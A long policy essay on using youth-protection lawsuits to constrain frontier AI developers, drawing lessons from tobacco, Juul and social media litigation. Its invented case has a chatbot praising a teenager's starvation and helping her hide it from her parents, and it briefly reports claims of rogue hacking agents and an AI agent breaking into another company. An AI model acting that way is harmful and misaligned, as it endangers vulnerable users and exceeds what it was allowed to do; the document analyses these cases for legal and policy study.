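# Youth-protection lawsuits as a way to constrain frontier AI developers

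## What youth-protection lawsuits are and how they might constrain AI companies

A youth-protection lawsuit is a suit over a product's harm to minors, or over false claims that the product is safe for them. Cigarette makers, vaping companies and social media platforms have faced such suits in the United States, and makers of AI chatbots now face them too. The public-interest litigation group Tech Justice Law filed the first wrongful-death case against a chatbot company in autumn 2024, according to the group's *Ensuring AI Safety*. It represented the mother of a boy who had used the companion app Character.AI. By October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was facing dozens of private suits, and that month eight states sued it on a single day, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

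OpenAI is also a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, so people who worry about much larger harms from AI follow these cases closely. They care about catastrophic-risk practices, which include how a developer tests, contains, and secures unreleased models and how it decides whether to train or release them. Congress has been slow to regulate these practices, but lawsuits don't require a new statute.

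### Who sues, and under which law

Families sue mainly under tort law, which lets people claim compensation when someone else's wrongful conduct injures them. Product liability is the part of tort law that covers defective products. A family that wins usually gets money for its own loss.

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, rely mainly on consumer-protection statutes, which forbid unfair or deceptive business conduct. Every state has such a law, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* notes. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* lists remedies including injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something), civil penalties paid to the state, and restitution for consumers. The attorney general does not represent individual consumers. Matthew Bergman, who represents families in both social media and chatbot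 cases, sees that as a strength. He told Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*, that Florida's attorney general can act "in the interests of the population in general", whereas Bergman can act only for his clients.

In practice, each of the two groups borrows legal claims from the other. Florida's suit against OpenAI uses product liability. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in tort. They added a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law so they could seek an injunction as well as damages, as the policy writer Dean Ball explained in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*.

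### One invented case, four claims

Suppose a company, Northlight, offers a chatbot, Pip, to anyone over 13. Its website describes Pip as "rigorously tested" and "safe for teens". Maya, who is 15, talks with Pip for hours a night over four months. She tells it that she has stopped eating. Pip, which Northlight's engineers tuned to be agreeable and to keep users talking, praises her discipline and suggests ways to hide her weight loss from her parents. She ends up in hospital with lasting heart damage. Before launch, Northlight's own testers had reported that Pip's safeguards weakened in long conversations, but Northlight left out a fix that would have shortened the average session.

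Maya's parents sue, and so does their state's attorney general. California's standard jury instructions show roughly what the parents would have to prove, though the details differ in other states.

The parents would probably begin by claiming a design defect. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), they must show that Northlight made or sold Pip, that Pip performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used or misused in an intended or foreseeable way, that Maya was harmed, and that Pip's failure was a substantial factor in that harm. Lawyers call this strict liability because Northlight can be liable even if it was careful. A judge might rule, however, that ordinary people don't have clear expectations of how safe a chatbot should be. The parents could then turn to an alternative test, under which a design is defective unless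 its benefits outweigh its risks. Once they had shown that Pip's design caused the injury, Northlight would have to prove that the benefits were greater, and it would find it awkward to explain why it discarded the fix. According to Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most American courts now use some version of this balancing test for design claims. Both tests apply only if a chatbot is legally a "product", which defendants dispute.

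Even a well-designed product can be defective for lack of a warning. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the parents must prove that the danger of long conversations was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when Northlight offered Pip. They must also prove that the danger was substantial, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that Northlight failed to warn of it adequately. Finally, they must connect the missing warning to the injury, so the claim fails if Maya would have carried on in the same way with a warning on her screen.

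For the negligence claim, jurors judge the company's conduct by deciding whether Northlight took the care that a reasonably careful designer would have taken. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), they must balance the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. The testers' report would be powerful evidence because it proves what Northlight knew. As with the other two claims, the parents must show that the company's failure was a substantial factor in Maya's injury.

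According to the notes to that instruction, California courts treat the duty to test a product as part of the duties to design it, make it and warn about it with care, reasoning that a failure to test "cannot by itself cause any injury". This matters greatly for catastrophic risk because a developer that skips its safety tests owes no damages if no one is injured.

The attorney general's claim is deceptive practice. State statutes vary, but the test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies under federal law shows what they generally require. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the target group, which in Pip's case means teenagers. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The attorney general would compare the words "rigorously tested" with the testers' report. She would often not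 need to prove that Pip injured Maya, or anyone. Of the four claims, this one comes closest to challenging a company's testing directly, but it depends heavily on what the company has told the public, so it is harder to bring against a developer that promises little.

### From complaint to appeal

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy. The complaint presents only the plaintiff's account, and a family often has little evidence beyond the chat logs. An attorney general may have more, because the office can use a civil investigative demand to obtain documents before it sues.

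The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. Northlight would argue that the law provides no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. It could also argue that a plaintiff lacks standing. The federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, explains that a plaintiff must show a connection to the matter and harm from it to have standing. Maya's parents could easily show both, but someone who only feared that Northlight's next model might escape from its test environment probably could not.

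If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side can compel the other to hand over documents and can question witnesses under oath. Disclosure, the first of the three hoped-for effects, starts here, and Maya's parents might not learn of the testers' report until this stage. But a judge can issue a protective order that keeps what the lawyers receive confidential, so the public may not see the documents until they surface in a court filing or at trial, and sometimes never sees them. After discovery, either side can seek summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute.

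When hundreds of families bring similar cases, courts often put them before one judge for pretrial work, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation in federal court. A few cases then go to early bellwether trials. The verdicts help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth, but don't decide them. To win, a plaintiff only has to persuade the jury that its account is more likely true than not, the standard that U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* calls a "preponderance of the evidence".

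The second effect, financial pressure, peaks at the verdict or settlement, when a company learns what it owes in damages or penalties. Mandatory design changes come at the same point, but they require either an injunction from a judge or a consent judgment, which is a settlement that the court can enforce as an order. The requests in the Raines' complaint included age verification, parental controls, automatic endings to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. However, most viable tort claims settle before judgment (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*), and a private settlement can leave the product unchanged.

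The loser can appeal. Appeals courts mostly review questions of law, and unlike a jury's verdict, their rulings bind lower courts in later cases. A case can take several years, or even decades, to go from filing to final judgment, while AI companies replace their models far more quickly.

Companies sometimes change their products before a court rules, because legal bills start when a suit is filed and a redesign can limit future claims. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, when many suits were already pending, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the suits were the reason.

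### Why start with children?

The strategic argument for these suits begins with a gap in tort law. A court needs an injured plaintiff. Maya has a name, a medical record and a transcript of what the chatbot told her. An engineered pandemic or an escaped AI model has no victims until it happens, and by then a lawsuit is not much use. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a company can pay out no more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against the part of a disaster that exceeds its resources. (The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed raising damages in smaller cases to make up for this.)

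Youth-protection lawsuits also have political appeal, because jurors can easily picture their own child in Maya's place and officials of both parties want to protect children. In August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General sent AI companies a letter on child safety from 44 attorneys general of states and territories, led by two Republicans and two Democrats. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," they wrote, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. But signing a letter takes less commitment than suing, and the states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 were less bipartisan. Of those eight states, all but Arizona had Republican attorneys general. By comparison, 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

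Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has made the entry-point argument most openly. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, he considers child safety the most viable pressure point for winning rules on pre-release testing, which could later expand to broader risks. In Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), he similarly argued that the lawsuits could lead to required tests for specific harms and break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated", though he conceded that such tests would be narrower than some people want. His institute has since drafted a model state bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), which would require independent testing of any chatbot that minors could foreseeably use.

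Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, compares AI models to car seats, which have to pass tests before they can be sold. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, he suggests that the habit of looking for what a product does wrong would benefit far more people than just children. But he was talking about safety audits required by statute, and much of the entry-point argument also concerns statutory requirements. A lawsuit would have to work indirectly, by changing either the company's own behaviour or the politics of regulation.

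### Who favours liability, and who doubts it

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor, values product liability partly because it brings out information about dangers. Suits over prescription drugs have uncovered dangers that regulators missed, and she expects suits over AI to do the same while legislators work out what to require. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they recommend liability as a stopgap now and a supplement to regulation later. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Washington is deadlocked.

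Ball's view is more interesting because he has long criticized American tort law. He called the Raine case "the tort system working as designed". Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, was central to the case, and he found no mention of it in the major AI statutes he checked. He still thinks unchecked liability could crush the American AI industry. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that judges without technical training will set rules for a technology whose safety norms are still forming. The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that private lawyers working for a share of the proceeds instigate some attorney general suits and that the penalties are disproportionate, though it accepts that such suits are the exception.

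Other critics do not object to protecting children but doubt that the benefits will extend beyond that. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he fears a patchwork of laws that address different risks in different ways. Leicht warns in *AI & Child Safety* that a narrow child-safety policy could use up political momentum that might have produced a broader policy.

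### Two questions to keep apart

The first question is whether youth-protection suits change how AI companies treat minors. The evidence is fairly concrete and includes age checks, parental controls, the chatbot's responses to a teenager in crisis, and whether these measures work. The second question is whether the suits also change how companies manage catastrophic risks, which does not follow from the first. Northlight could satisfy Maya's parents and the attorney general by building a separate teen version of Pip without changing how it tests or secures its next model. The technical work also differs. Ball noted in 2025 that researchers had better methods for measuring whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon than for deciding how a chatbot should respond to a troubled teenager.

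These lawsuits could still affect how companies handle other risks. A court-ordered audit could cover those risks too, discovery could turn up documents about safety testing in general, and a large enough financial cost could make a board more cautious across the business.

The October 2026 state suits combine claims about harm to children with claims about broader AI safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that the states accuse OpenAI of releasing rogue "cyberhacking agents" and of misleading the public about its safety testing, and that Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and is reviewing its misaligned models, and that it has found nothing close to an incident discovered in July, when an AI agent hacked into another AI company. If OpenAI changes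 how it tests its agents, it may be hard to tell whether the harm to children contributed to the change or whether the hacking alone would have been enough.

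## What the tobacco and vaping lawsuits achieved

People who hope lawsuits will change AI companies often have tobacco in mind, but they less often mention that suing cigarette companies did not work for forty years. Smokers began filing suits in 1954, and the industry paid them nothing until the mid-1990s. Then states began to sue. Within five years, the companies had agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion, take down their billboards, stop using cartoon characters and publish millions of internal documents. Teenage smoking fell steeply afterwards, though the suits were only one of several causes. Cigarettes stayed on sale, and they remained largely unregulated until 2009.

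### Why individual smokers lost

In the early cases the companies argued that nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer, and that they could not have foreseen the danger. Jurors believed them. In 1960, in a suit over the lung cancer of a smoker named Lartigue, a jury sided with R.J. Reynolds, and the judge later wrote that he was sure the jurors had simply found no proof of causation. The company's own files might have changed their minds, according to Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), in *Decades of Deceit*. A Reynolds scientist had concluded in 1953 that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists visited the American companies and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. (Ciresi and his co-authors were Minnesota's lawyers in its later suit, so they are hardly neutral,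 but they quote the industry's papers at length.)

By the 1980s every pack carried a health warning, and the companies reversed their argument. They now said everybody knew smoking was dangerous, so anyone who smoked had chosen the risk. The industry's lawyers knew that addiction was the obvious reply. A Tobacco Institute employee wrote in 1980 that the industry "can't defend continued smoking as free choice" if the smoker was addicted. The memo stayed secret until the Minnesota case.

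The companies also made suing them ruinously expensive. One Reynolds lawyer, borrowing from General Patton, wrote that the company had won by making its opponents spend all of their money. Its lawyers resisted every request for documents, questioned plaintiffs for days and obtained confidentiality orders, so that each new family had to start from nothing. The firm behind *Cipollone*, the best-known case of the 1980s, asked to withdraw from tobacco litigation in 1993 after ten years of work. Legislators sometimes helped the industry too. In 1988 California barred most smokers' suits, a law it repealed ten years later, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids notes. (Congress gave gun makers a broad shield of their own in 2005.)

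### Mangini and the cartoon camel

Janet Mangini, a family lawyer in San Francisco, found a way around these problems before any state did. In December 1991 she sued R.J. Reynolds over Joe Camel, the cartoon character in its Camel advertisements. She asked for an injunction under California's unfair-competition statute, which the Raines later used against OpenAI, and did not claim to be ill. At the time, anyone could bring such a suit on behalf of the general public. Since California voters changed the law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue.

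Mangini alleged that Camel's share of teenage smokers had grown from 0.5 percent in 1988 to at least 25 percent in 1992, and that sales to teenagers had risen from $6 million a year to $476 million. She argued that advertising cigarettes to minors was an unfair business practice because California banned selling cigarettes to them.

Reynolds replied that federal law preempted, or displaced, the state law on which Mangini relied, because Congress had forbidden states to impose advertising rules "based on smoking and health". The trial judge agreed, but the Supreme Court of California unanimously let the case go ahead in *Mangini v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1994). The justices reasoned that a duty not to encourage illegal sales to children was not based on smoking and health.

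In discovery, Reynolds and its advertising agencies had to produce several million pages, and Mangini's lawyers published the most damaging ones. *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents Produced in Mangini* (Coughlin and Janecek, 1998) quotes a 1974 presentation in which the company's head of marketing told the parent company's board that people aged 14 to 24 "represent tomorrow's cigarette business". According to a 1976 planning document stamped secret, Reynolds had to establish a successful new brand among 14- to 18-year-olds soon.

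San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Jose and ten counties joined the suit in May 1997. As the December trial date approached, Reynolds asked what it would take to settle, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told it to end the campaign. Reynolds did so, paid the cities and counties $10 million, mainly for anti-smoking work with young people, and agreed to the release of its documents on youth marketing.

In the settlement, Reynolds acknowledged Mangini's suit as "an early, significant and unique driver" of the controversy that led it to drop Joe Camel. That is unusually direct evidence of the suit's influence, though Mangini's lawyers negotiated the wording. Reynolds also faced other pressure. The FTC brought a complaint over the campaign in May 1997, and in June the major companies and a group of attorneys general proposed a national settlement that would have banned cartoon characters.

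Mangini's legal theory did not last. In 2001 the US Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules against cigarette advertising near schools, holding that concerns about young smokers could not be separated from concerns about smoking and health. Six years later, in *In re Tobacco Cases II*, the California Supreme Court accepted that this reasoning also defeated Mangini's claim, and overruled its own earlier decision. But the restrictions the claim had helped bring about remained in place. Joe Camel did not come back, because the companies had already agreed in a settlement with the states to stop using cartoons and targeting young people. They had also waived any argument that the settlement's terms violated the Constitution.

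### What changed when states sued

Mississippi and Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in 1994, and the other states followed over the next few years. They sought injunctions and repayment of what they had spent on treating sick smokers, largely through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies could not easily defend themselves against a state by arguing that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. A state could also use evidence of disease across a whole population, whereas a family had to show what had caused one person's tumour. States would also not run out of money as quickly as a small law firm.

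The states had good timing as well. In 1994 a congressional committee questioned the industry's chief executives, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclosed new information about the companies' conduct. That same year Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, leaked about 4,000 pages of that company's documents. The state suits would have started with much less evidence without the leak and officials willing to take on the industry.

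Minnesota accused the tobacco companies of selling a legal product illegally by "targeting children" and manipulating nicotine, as its lead lawyer, Michael Ciresi, later put it (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2023). The state did not try to ban cigarettes. Ciresi explained that taking them off the market was a job for government. Most of the money at stake was for adults' illnesses, but harm to children was central to the accusation.

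### The Minnesota archive

In 1994, many lawyers thought the important documents were already public. The tobacco companies offered Minnesota only what they had produced in earlier cases, and Minnesota refused. Brown & Williamson, which had handed over 1,350 pages before 1994, eventually produced more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. In total, the defendants produced about 35 million pages.

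The most useful early victory was getting access to the tobacco companies' document indexes. The companies' lawyers had catalogued millions of smoking-related documents in the 1980s, and Reynolds alone had spent $90 million on its catalogue. Minnesota obtained the basic entries, such as dates, authors and titles, after sixteen months, eight trial-court orders and three failed appeals by the industry. The indexes mattered because there were too many documents to read in full. The judge calculated that five lawyers reading a page a minute, twelve hours a day, would need nine years to read nine million pages, and the companies eventually produced almost four times that many.

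The court then turned to the documents that the companies had withheld as privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice, but the industry had also used it to withhold scientific research by running that research through its lawyers. The court found that many of the documents contained science rather than legal advice. For others it applied the crime-fraud exception, under which a company cannot use privilege to hide communications that further a crime or fraud. The companies handed over about 40,000 documents when the trial was nearly over, according to Walburn's *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (1999). The industry settled on 8 May 1998, just before the case was due to go to the jury.

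Under the settlement, Minnesota was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years, and its co-plaintiff, the insurer Blue Cross, $469 million. The tobacco companies accepted an injunction against misrepresenting facts and targeting children. They also agreed to a nationwide ban on paying film-makers to show people smoking, which the Minnesota Daily reported a jury could not have imposed.

The settlement's most lasting effect may have been to keep the documents public, in one warehouse near Minneapolis and another in England. By the time the Minnesota warehouse closed in August 2021, it held 93 million pages, which had informed more than 500 peer-reviewed studies and hundreds of later trials, according to Carrier's *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco* (2021). Federal prosecutors relied on the documents to win a 2006 ruling that the companies had engaged in racketeering.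 The judge also ordered the companies to keep sending documents to the archive, according to MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006). Individual smokers started winning too, and one expert witness who has testified in more than 100 trials told Carrier that they now win about three in four.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies settled with the 46 states that had not already made their own deals, along with the District of Columbia and five territories. More than 40 smaller companies joined later. The contract, called the Master Settlement Agreement, has no end date.

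In the settlement, the companies promised not to target anyone under 18, "directly or indirectly". They may not use cartoons, put up billboards, advertise on buses and trains, pay for their brands to appear in films, sell branded T-shirts or sponsor concerts. They also may not oppose certain kinds of state laws meant to keep tobacco from minors. They had to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had promoted doubt about the dangers of smoking, and put the documents from the state suits online.

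The general promise turned out to need numerical limits. The agreement did not specifically restrict magazine advertisements, and a 2001 study by King and Siegel in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that magazine advertisements for the brands most popular with young smokers reached more than 80 percent of young Americans in 2000. California sued R.J. Reynolds, and Myers (2002), in *California Judge Finds R.J. Reynolds Guilty of Marketing to Kids*, welcomed a $20 million fine as proof that the agreement "has teeth". An appeals court then told the judge to reconsider the amount, and Reynolds settled for $11.4 million in penalties plus costs, as California Healthline's *R.J. Reynolds Settles Advertising Lawsuit for $11.4M in Penalties* reported. Reynolds also agreed not to advertise in any magazine with a teenage readership of 15 percent or more, a limit that outsiders can check.

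Each year an independent auditor calculates the payments by taking a base sum, raising it by inflation or 3 percent, whichever is greater, and lowering it roughly in proportion to any fall in cigarette sales since 1997. With invented numbers, a base of $100 million, 3 percent inflation and a 10 percent drop in sales would give $100 million × 1.03 × 0.90, or $92.7 million. The four original companies then divide the bill by market share. The payments work much like a tax on each pack, which smokers pay through higher prices. *A Complex Achievement* gives the original estimate of the payments as $206 billion through 2025. The states had received about $165 billion by April 2024, according to the State of Connecticut's *Master Settlement Agreement Update* (2024).

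The companies that signed the agreement feared that small rivals would undercut them, since non-signers did not have to make the settlement payments. The agreement therefore lets signatories pay a state less if they lose enough market share to non-signers. A state can protect its payments by passing a model law that comes with the agreement. The law requires each non-signer to pay similar amounts into an escrow account to cover any judgment the state later wins against that company. The company gets back whatever is left after 25 years. Every settling state passed a version of the law.

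The states must also "diligently enforce" it, and the two sides have argued for two decades about whether the states do. Philip Morris began withholding disputed sums in 2009, according to the New Mexico Legislature (2013). Massachusetts recovered $600 million only in 2024, in a deal covering seven years of these disputes, according to Insurance Journal's *Massachusetts Resolves Disputes Worth $600M with Tobacco Manufacturers* (2024).

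### Did smoking fall because of it?

Smoking certainly fell. *The Master Settlement Agreement*, the National Association of Attorneys General's own summary of the deal, credits it with "a profound effect". It reports that cigarette consumption dropped by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 6.0 percent in 2019.

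These before-and-after figures can't separate the settlement's effect from the effects of other changes over the same 22 years. States and the federal government raised tobacco taxes, cities banned smoking indoors, and in the later years many teenagers vaped instead of smoking.

The settlement's effect on price is easier to measure because it came all at once. In a 2006 study in the *Journal of Health Economics*, Levy and Meara put the November 1998 increase at 45 cents a pack, or 21 percent. Using records of about 10 million births, they compared smoking during pregnancy before and after the increase, adjusting for the decline already under way. Smoking fell, but by less than half as much as earlier research on prices had predicted. Teenagers tend to have less money than pregnant women and may respond more strongly to prices, but the study is still a reason to doubt that the settlement explains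 most of the long decline in smoking. A reasonable reading is that the settlement sped up the decline, mostly through prices, and that the marketing bans and the documents helped by amounts that are harder to measure.

### What the settlement left alone

The states had nearly obtained much more. The national deal proposed in June 1997 would have confirmed the FDA's authority over tobacco and made the industry pay for the oversight (National Center for Public Policy Research, *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997*, 1997). But it needed an act of Congress, partly because the companies wanted protection from lawsuits in return, and Congress did not pass one. The 1998 agreement was therefore limited to what the two sides could do by contract.

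The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement dealt with how the companies sold cigarettes and did little about what was in them. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, its omissions included FDA authority, stronger warning labels, second-hand smoke and vending machines. Its advertising ban covered cartoons but not human figures such as the Marlboro cowboy. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no power over tobacco under existing law. Congress granted it that power only in 2009, so for eleven years after the settlement no federal agency could tell a company to change its cigarettes.

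At least one settlement, however, restricted the product itself. In 2006 Reynolds agreed with the attorneys general of 39 states to stop selling its candy-, fruit- and alcohol-flavoured cigarettes (South Dakota Attorney General's Office, *Attorneys General and R.J. Reynolds Reach Historic Settlement*). The attorneys general could treat sweet flavours as a form of marketing to children, but they had no comparable argument about nicotine levels in ordinary cigarettes that adults smoked.

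In return, the states released the companies from claims over past conduct and from most future claims over the health costs of smoking, although they can still sue over new fraud or deception. A similarly broad release in a settlement with an AI company could prevent a state from suing over a danger that nobody had discovered when it settled.

### How the states came to depend on the money

The agreement does not restrict how states spend the payments, and legislatures put much of the money into their general budgets. Those budgets therefore depended partly on people continuing to smoke. In 1999, a representative in the North Dakota Legislature asked Heidi Heitkamp, the state's attorney general, whether the money would disappear if nearly everyone stopped smoking, and she said it would.

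Some states then borrowed against future payments. In 2002 Washington State's Tobacco Settlement Authority issued bonds backed by about 29 percent of the state's future receipts, so investors also had a stake in cigarette sales. The conflict became public in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty attorneys general, whose predecessors had compared the industry to drug dealers a few years earlier, asked the court to lower the bond.

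The states kept suing the companies over advertising, and they still sue over unpaid money. Minnesota recently won a ruling that Philip Morris and Reynolds had wrongly used a cut in the federal corporate tax rate to reduce what they owed, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *Ellison Continues Pursuing Owed Tobacco Settlement Money*. But the payments gave every state a reason to want the companies to stay solvent. An AI settlement that paid states a share of future revenue would give them the same incentive, and they might then hesitate to ask for anything that slowed the business down.

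### Juul: a faster case with a less certain result

The vaping suits moved much faster. Juul Labs launched its e-cigarette, a slim device with flavoured nicotine pods, in 2015. In December 2018 Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul, valuing the company at $38 billion. In May 2019 North Carolina became the first state to sue Juul. Families and school districts also sued, and a federal judge in California oversaw thousands of their cases in a multidistrict litigation.

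Juul settled with almost everyone who sued it. It agreed to pay about $440 million to more than thirty states and Puerto Rico in September 2022, and another $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia in April 2023. Between those agreements, it settled with around 10,000 families, school districts and other plaintiffs for as much as $1.7 billion, according to press reports. Altria settled most of the cases against it for $235 million in May 2023, during a trial brought by San Francisco's school district.

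Only Minnesota took Juul and Altria through most of a state trial, with Tara Sutton, a co-author of *Decades of Deceit*, among its lawyers. After three weeks in court, the companies agreed to pay $60.5 million over eight years. This was the highest amount per resident among the 48 states and territories that settled, according to JD Supra's *Minnesota Settles Lawsuit Against JUUL*. The total is about a hundredth of what Minnesota expected from the cigarette companies in 1998. Courthouse News reported that the companies also had to pay for a public archive of their documents, which must stay open for at least ten years.

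The conduct terms in Juul's 2022 settlement resemble those in the earlier tobacco settlement. Juul agreed not to market to young people, use cartoons, pay for product placement or show anyone under 35 in its advertisements. It also accepted limits on how much a customer could buy at once. It had already dropped most of these practices before it settled.

Juul's value collapsed over the same period. By the end of 2022 Altria valued its stake at $250 million, about 2 percent of what it had paid. Juul cut roughly 30 percent of its staff that November and needed money from investors to avoid bankruptcy. Both the lawsuits and the FDA contributed to this. In June 2022 the agency ordered Juul off the market, citing gaps in the company's evidence on whether harmful chemicals could leak from the pods. A court blocked the order within a day, and the FDA soon suspended it, then withdrew it in 2024.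 Juul remained on sale after the lawsuits, and in July 2025 the FDA authorised its device with tobacco and menthol pods.

Youth vaping did fall. The figures below, from the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey, are the share of high-school students who had vaped in the previous 30 days.

| Year | Share who vaped | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% | Juul's sales take off |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Altria buys its stake in December |
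| 2019 | 27.5% | First state suit in May; Juul withdraws fruit and mint pods in the autumn; Congress raises the purchase age to 21 in December |
| 2020 | 19.6% | FDA acts against most flavoured pods from February |
| 2021 | 11.3% | Many students at home; first state settlement in June |
| 2022 | 14.1% | Large multistate settlement in September |
| 2023 | 10.0% | Remaining states settle |
| 2024 | 7.8% | Disposable brands dominate |

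The settlement terms can't account for most of the decline, because the rate had already fallen from 27.5 to 11.3 percent before the first state settled. The pandemic can't explain the first drop, because the 2020 survey stopped in mid-March, just as schools were closing, but it probably explains part of the second. Students at home had fewer chances to vape with friends, and many answered the 2021 survey there, which makes that year hard to compare with the others.

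The remaining possible causes are the higher purchase age, the loss of flavours and alarm over the 2019 outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries. The suits may have mattered indirectly, because Juul pulled its flavours while facing lawsuits, an FDA crackdown and a threatened federal ban. These pressures came too close together for the survey to show which mattered most.

Many teenagers also switched to disposable e-cigarettes such as Puff Bar and later Elf Bar, which were often imported from China. The FDA's 2020 policy covered flavoured pods but not disposables, and the companies making these disposables had not signed any settlement. The tobacco settlement included a model law to deal with companies that had not signed, but the Juul settlements had no equivalent.

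### Which conditions hold for AI

The tobacco suits succeeded once public plaintiffs could sue under broad statutes without having to defend an individual smoker's choices. AI companies already face such plaintiffs, including the states suing OpenAI. Jurors are also less likely to blame a 15-year-old for her choices than to blame an adult who smoked for thirty years after reading the warning.

The hope that lawsuits will uncover revealing documents is also reasonable, but less secure. Tobacco lawyers had a leak to guide them, and they still needed four years and a determined judge to get the rest. It is still largely unknown whether AI companies hold anything as damaging. If they do, the Minnesota case suggests that it matters a great deal whether a settlement makes the documents public, because most of the benefit there came later, from researchers and plaintiffs who had no part in the original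 suit.

The AI cases differ most from the tobacco cases in scale. The states could show that cigarettes had killed millions of people and cost the states billions of dollars in medical bills. The deaths allegedly linked to chatbots are terrible but few by comparison, and no state has spent nearly as much on treating chatbot users as it spent through Medicaid on smoking. The Juul cases are a closer match, because they also concerned new users rather than decades of disease, and the sums were far smaller. Those sums were still serious for a company with one product, but a large AI developer with many kinds of customers could absorb them more easily.

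The tobacco deal also relied on a few companies selling nearly all the cigarettes in the country, and on laws in every settling state to deal with the other manufacturers. The first condition roughly holds for AI, since few companies train the most capable models. But teenagers can switch chatbots even more easily than they switched e-cigarettes, and some models can be downloaded and run without going through a company. If a settlement bound only OpenAI, for example, teenagers could move to other chatbots, as they moved to disposable e-cigarettes.

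Visibility is the hardest condition to meet for catastrophic-risk practices. Anyone could see a billboard, count a magazine's teenage readers or audit cigarette shipments. An investigator can check a chatbot's behaviour towards minors fairly easily by opening an account as a teenager, but nobody outside a developer can see how it contains an unreleased model. A settlement could require an independent auditor to check this, and the companies could agree by contract to terms that a court might never impose, as the tobacco companies did. But the states would need a reason to ask for such terms. In 1998 they used their leverage mainly to restrict advertising and obtain money, and changes to the cigarette itself had to wait for Congress.

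## What the social media lawsuits have achieved

The states that sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, won changes to the product itself, while state lawsuits against cigarette companies mostly changed how cigarettes were advertised. In August 2026, just over a week into a jury trial, Meta agreed to cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and pay 47 states at least $12 billion. Juries in Los Angeles and Santa Fe had already found against the company that spring. Most of the new limits don't take effect until 2027, so nobody knows yet whether they will help teenagers.

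### From content to design

Parents who sued social media companies over what their children had seen usually lost, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for what other people post. Lawyers therefore began suing over the platforms' features instead, such as endless feeds, autoplay, notifications, like counts, weak age checks and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

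An early success came in 2021, in *Lemmon v. Snap*. The parents of two boys killed in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that showed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the parents blamed Snap's own design rather than anyone's message.

Hundreds of families and school districts then brought similar suits against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, in a multidistrict litigation that began in October 2022. The California state cases went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles.

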